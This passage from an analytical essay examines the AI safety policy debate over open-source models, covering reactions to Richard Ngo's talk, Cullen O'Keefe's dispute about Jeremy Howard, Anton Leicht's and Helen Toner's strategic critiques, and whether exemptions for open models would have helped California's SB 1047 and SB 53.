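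The talk annoyed people it was meant to persuade. One critic of mainstream environmentalism agreed with Ngo's general point but found his version too extreme to take seriously. Ngo replied that he had been deliberately provocative but conceded that in this case it was probably "a bit of an own goal". Others rejected his claim that the American right and Silicon Valley stood for decentralisation, pointing out that the left also worries about concentrated power and that technology billionaires stand to gain from it.

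The objection most relevant to the open-source dispute came from a commenter called Noosphere89, who thought that restraining open source might eventually be necessary for human survival and that advocates should be prepared to win that fight. But Noosphere89 regretted that advocates had pushed for rules before most people cared about AI, dividing opinion when they had no public support to draw on.

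### Was Jeremy Howard driven away?

When Ngo posted the talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, one commenter claimed that safety advocates had failed to appreciate open-source developers' fear of concentrated power, and that this had caused "a completely unnecessary polarisation". The commenter's example was Howard.

The commenter was probably JWS, a pseudonymous user of the site. In December 2024, JWS praised Ngo's essay in *JWS's Shortform* (2023), a running thread of short posts, and worried that the field had a "legitimacy problem". The comment under the talk opens with similar praise.

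Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of "Frontier AI Regulation", disputed the example. He made three main points:

- The paper had acknowledged each of Howard's major arguments, and Howard's essay was much harsher in tone than the paper.
- Howard objected to licensing itself, so no change of wording would have satisfied him. At a webinar on the paper, the speakers asked him whether he would still publish a model that turned out to be more like an atomic bomb than like the right to vote. He answered that AI was not like an atomic bomb.
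- Policy researchers should politely argue for what they believe and admit their uncertainties. If they begin with a compromise, they misreport their own views and let less scrupulous people set the terms of debate.

He wrote that "people being mad at you is the price of trying to influence policy". He also thought Howard's essay had improved the debate and conceded that the paper should have discussed centralisation at greater length.

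The commenter replied that one page of acknowledgement was unlikely to satisfy someone who saw concentrated power as the central problem. People would have been angry anyway, but how angry they became and which allies advocates could have won depended on what advocates did. The commenter also refused to blame the SB 1047 disaster entirely on accelerationists and investors.

The commenter then suggested that Howard might have hardened between July and November 2023, as advocates kept pressing for legislation, but this relies on a mistaken date. Howard's essay is from 10 July 2023, within days of the paper, and O'Keefe pointed out that every opinion they were discussing came from that month. The commenter's evidence of escalation was a preliminary bill that Scott Wiener introduced in September, too late to have influenced the essay. If anything, Howard later became more accommodating, since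 he suggested amendments to SB 1047 in June 2024.

O'Keefe was right about Howard, who objected to the policy itself. Howard had reviewed drafts of the paper, which is about as much consultation as any critic could expect.

But O'Keefe's general argument depends on a narrow definition of "unnecessary". He reasoned that Howard's hostility was unreasonable and that the paper therefore hadn't caused it unnecessarily. An advocate who wants a law passed has to deal with unreasonable reactions too. Without becoming vague, the paper could have argued just as firmly for licensing dangerous models and left out the appendix's suggestion of rules for open models trained with far less compute. O'Keefe agreed with the other commenter's reply except for its use of Howard as an example and its advice to avoid polarisation, so the two were closer than they sounded.

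### Leicht and Toner on strategy

None of SB 1047's three sponsors appears to have published a full review of the campaign. The nearest substitute comes from Anton Leicht, a policy writer who wants safety policy to succeed. In December 2024, *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) reviewed the two years of work since ChatGPT's release and concluded that the political opportunity had been too small for people's ambitions.

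Leicht explained why two months later, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*. He credited the successes of 2023, such as the UK's AI Safety Institute and its first AI summit, to advocates who reached politicians before anyone else did. The politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed experts who could explain it. By 2025 they thought they understood it, and the experts were no longer neutral. Anyone could look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, and Leicht thought that was enough to discredit many of them.

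If Leicht is right, advocates had their best chance of being heard in 2023, when there was the least evidence for strict rules. This complicates Noosphere89's complaint that they moved too early. Waiting until the public was alarmed would have given them a stronger case but a much less open-minded audience. One option would have been to spend 2023 pushing for modest institutions that could gather evidence, and to leave strict rules for later.

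Leicht also saw little political support for safety rules. Voters approved of them in polls but didn't treat them as a priority. Neither party had adopted the cause, and the rules were too costly to pass quietly with votes from both. He warned advocates against relabelling "safety" as "security" while keeping the same demands, and against another fight like the one over SB 1047 in California. He also asked which recommendations from 2023 they were willing to give up.

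SB 53 supports the first warning more than the second. Wiener returned to the California legislature and won, but only after changing his demands as well as the label, giving up audits, the shutdown duty and any power to stop a release.

In a sequel to this essay, published in his newsletter *Threading the Needle* on 24 February 2025, Leicht called for a more varied set of safety organisations, so that one group's failure would hurt the others less. The history of open-model proposals supports him. Critics used thresholds from the Center for AI Policy and PauseAI against the whole movement, including people who had never endorsed those thresholds. Separate organisations with clearly different policies might have limited the damage, but only if the moderate ones had publicly disagreed.

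Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also had doubts about many favourite safety policies. In 2025 she borrowed the writer Virginia Postrel's distinction between dynamism, where people experiment and correct mistakes without central direction, and stasis, where an authority tries to control change. Toner thought that many of these policies leaned towards stasis, and that people who took the risks seriously should look for ones that didn't. On misuse, she preferred to assume that dangerous abilities would inevitably spread, and to build defences in the time between a leading model first gaining an ability and everyone having access to it. Open-source developers can accept this more easily than a ban, but for hacking the interval may already be too short.

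### Were the proposals right?

The argument so far mixes three questions: whether the proposals were good policy, whether advocates could have presented them better, and whether the gain was worth the hostility. O'Keefe, for example, could be right that licences were justified even if pressing for them was bad politics.

Suppose that from the spring of 2023 safety advocates had exempted open models from all their proposals, and had asked for licences, tests or security rules only for models whose weights a company kept private.

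The exemption would have been better policy for the proposals that would have covered models like Llama 2. Advocates would have given up only a precaution that turned out to be years early.

SB 1047 is a harder case. An exemption for open models would have removed the bill's power to stop the release of a dangerous one. It would also have encouraged irreversible releases, because a company with a dangerous closed model could have escaped every duty by publishing the weights.

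Still, the power mattered less than both sides assumed. The open models that worried governments in 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies, and California would have had trouble enforcing SB 1047 against them. In practice the bill would mainly have restrained Meta and other American developers.

A narrower exemption would have avoided the loophole. Open developers could have had the same duties as closed ones to test their models and publish the results, without being responsible for what other people did to the weights after release. SB 53 is close to this, though it mostly requires companies to disclose their tests and doesn't prescribe them. That was about the right policy for open models on the evidence of 2024, but on the evidence of 2026 it leaves a gap, because a company may still publish a model it knows is good at hacking.

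### Would better presentation or consultation have helped?

Earlier consultation would have helped with mistakes. Any open-source lawyer would have noticed the problem with SB 1047's shutdown duty on a first reading. Legislators corrected it in June, but the first draft of a bill is the one that people hear about, and Fei-Fei Li was still warning about a "kill switch" in August.

The Center for AI Policy could likewise have avoided its trillion-token threshold by showing the draft to a few open-source developers first, which would have taken little effort.

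It would also have helped if advocates had been honest about the effects of their proposals. People forgive a disagreement more easily than a reassurance that turns out to be false, and 1a3orn's list was powerful because it included several such reassurances from advocates.

No amount of consultation would have removed the disagreement over whether anyone should be able to block an open release. Howard's case shows this.

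An exemption from the start would have done much more, because it would have changed the policy itself. Li predicted a "death knell" for academic AI largely because she expected researchers to lose access to open models, and the most realistic fears of the campus researchers and the founders who signed the veto letter also rested largely on that loss. Without these concerns, the remaining opponents would mostly have been people who disliked regulating AI development at all, such as Yann LeCun, and companies that expected to pay for compliance. They would still have opposed the bill, but they would have found it harder to recruit academics, and Pelosi would have had no obvious academic authority to cite.

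Open-source developers might not have trusted the exemption. The campus researchers already distrusted SB 1047's "near-term carve outs", and a legislature can delete an exemption as easily as it adds one. A promise from a campaign group would have been even less credible, given how often these groups revised their thresholds. To convince developers, advocates would have had to put the exemption in the text of every proposal and be ready to oppose any bill that left it out.

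### Was the policy gain worth the cost?

It's hard to see what the low thresholds of 2023 achieved. No government adopted them as a limit on open release, and critics were still using them as evidence in 2024. An organisation that wanted strict rules for future models would have done better not to mention a threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

The case for having the fight is stronger with SB 1047. Newsom vetoed the bill, but on the same day he appointed the experts whose report led to SB 53. Without the fight there might have been no report, and the legislature might then have had no reason to act. This would support O'Keefe's view that advocates should argue for what they really want and let others bargain them down.

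Legislators could instead have introduced a bill like SB 53 in February 2024. Newsom might have signed it that September, a year before he signed SB 53, and most academics would have had little to object to. But advocates would have had less room to bargain. SB 53 began as a fairly modest bill, and legislators still weakened it in the final weeks. They would probably have weakened a modest bill in 2024 too, since it would have had no expert report supporting it and no harsher predecessor to make it look reasonable.

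The harm is as uncertain as the benefit. Leicht's point about discredited experts is plausible, but he gives no figures, and there is no good evidence that academics in general lost trust in safety advocates. The damage among open-source developers is better documented. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo urges people who think advocacy is worth the harm it does to look for ways to reduce that harm while keeping the benefits. By that standard, SB 1047 did badly early on and better later. Its sponsors could have included the shutdown exemption and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning in the first draft without giving up anything they ended up keeping.

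Some advocates reject this reasoning. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, writes that his campaign group, ControlAI, ignored warnings about the risks of speaking bluntly and advice to stick to current issues. In a little over a year it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers about extinction and superintelligence, and 112 backed its campaign, which calls for binding regulation. That is good evidence that plain talk about extinction doesn't frighten politicians away. It is much weaker evidence about researchers, who in 2024 were mostly objecting to what a bill would do to the models they worked with. Lawmakers who sign a campaign statement also haven't yet had to vote on a clause about open weights.
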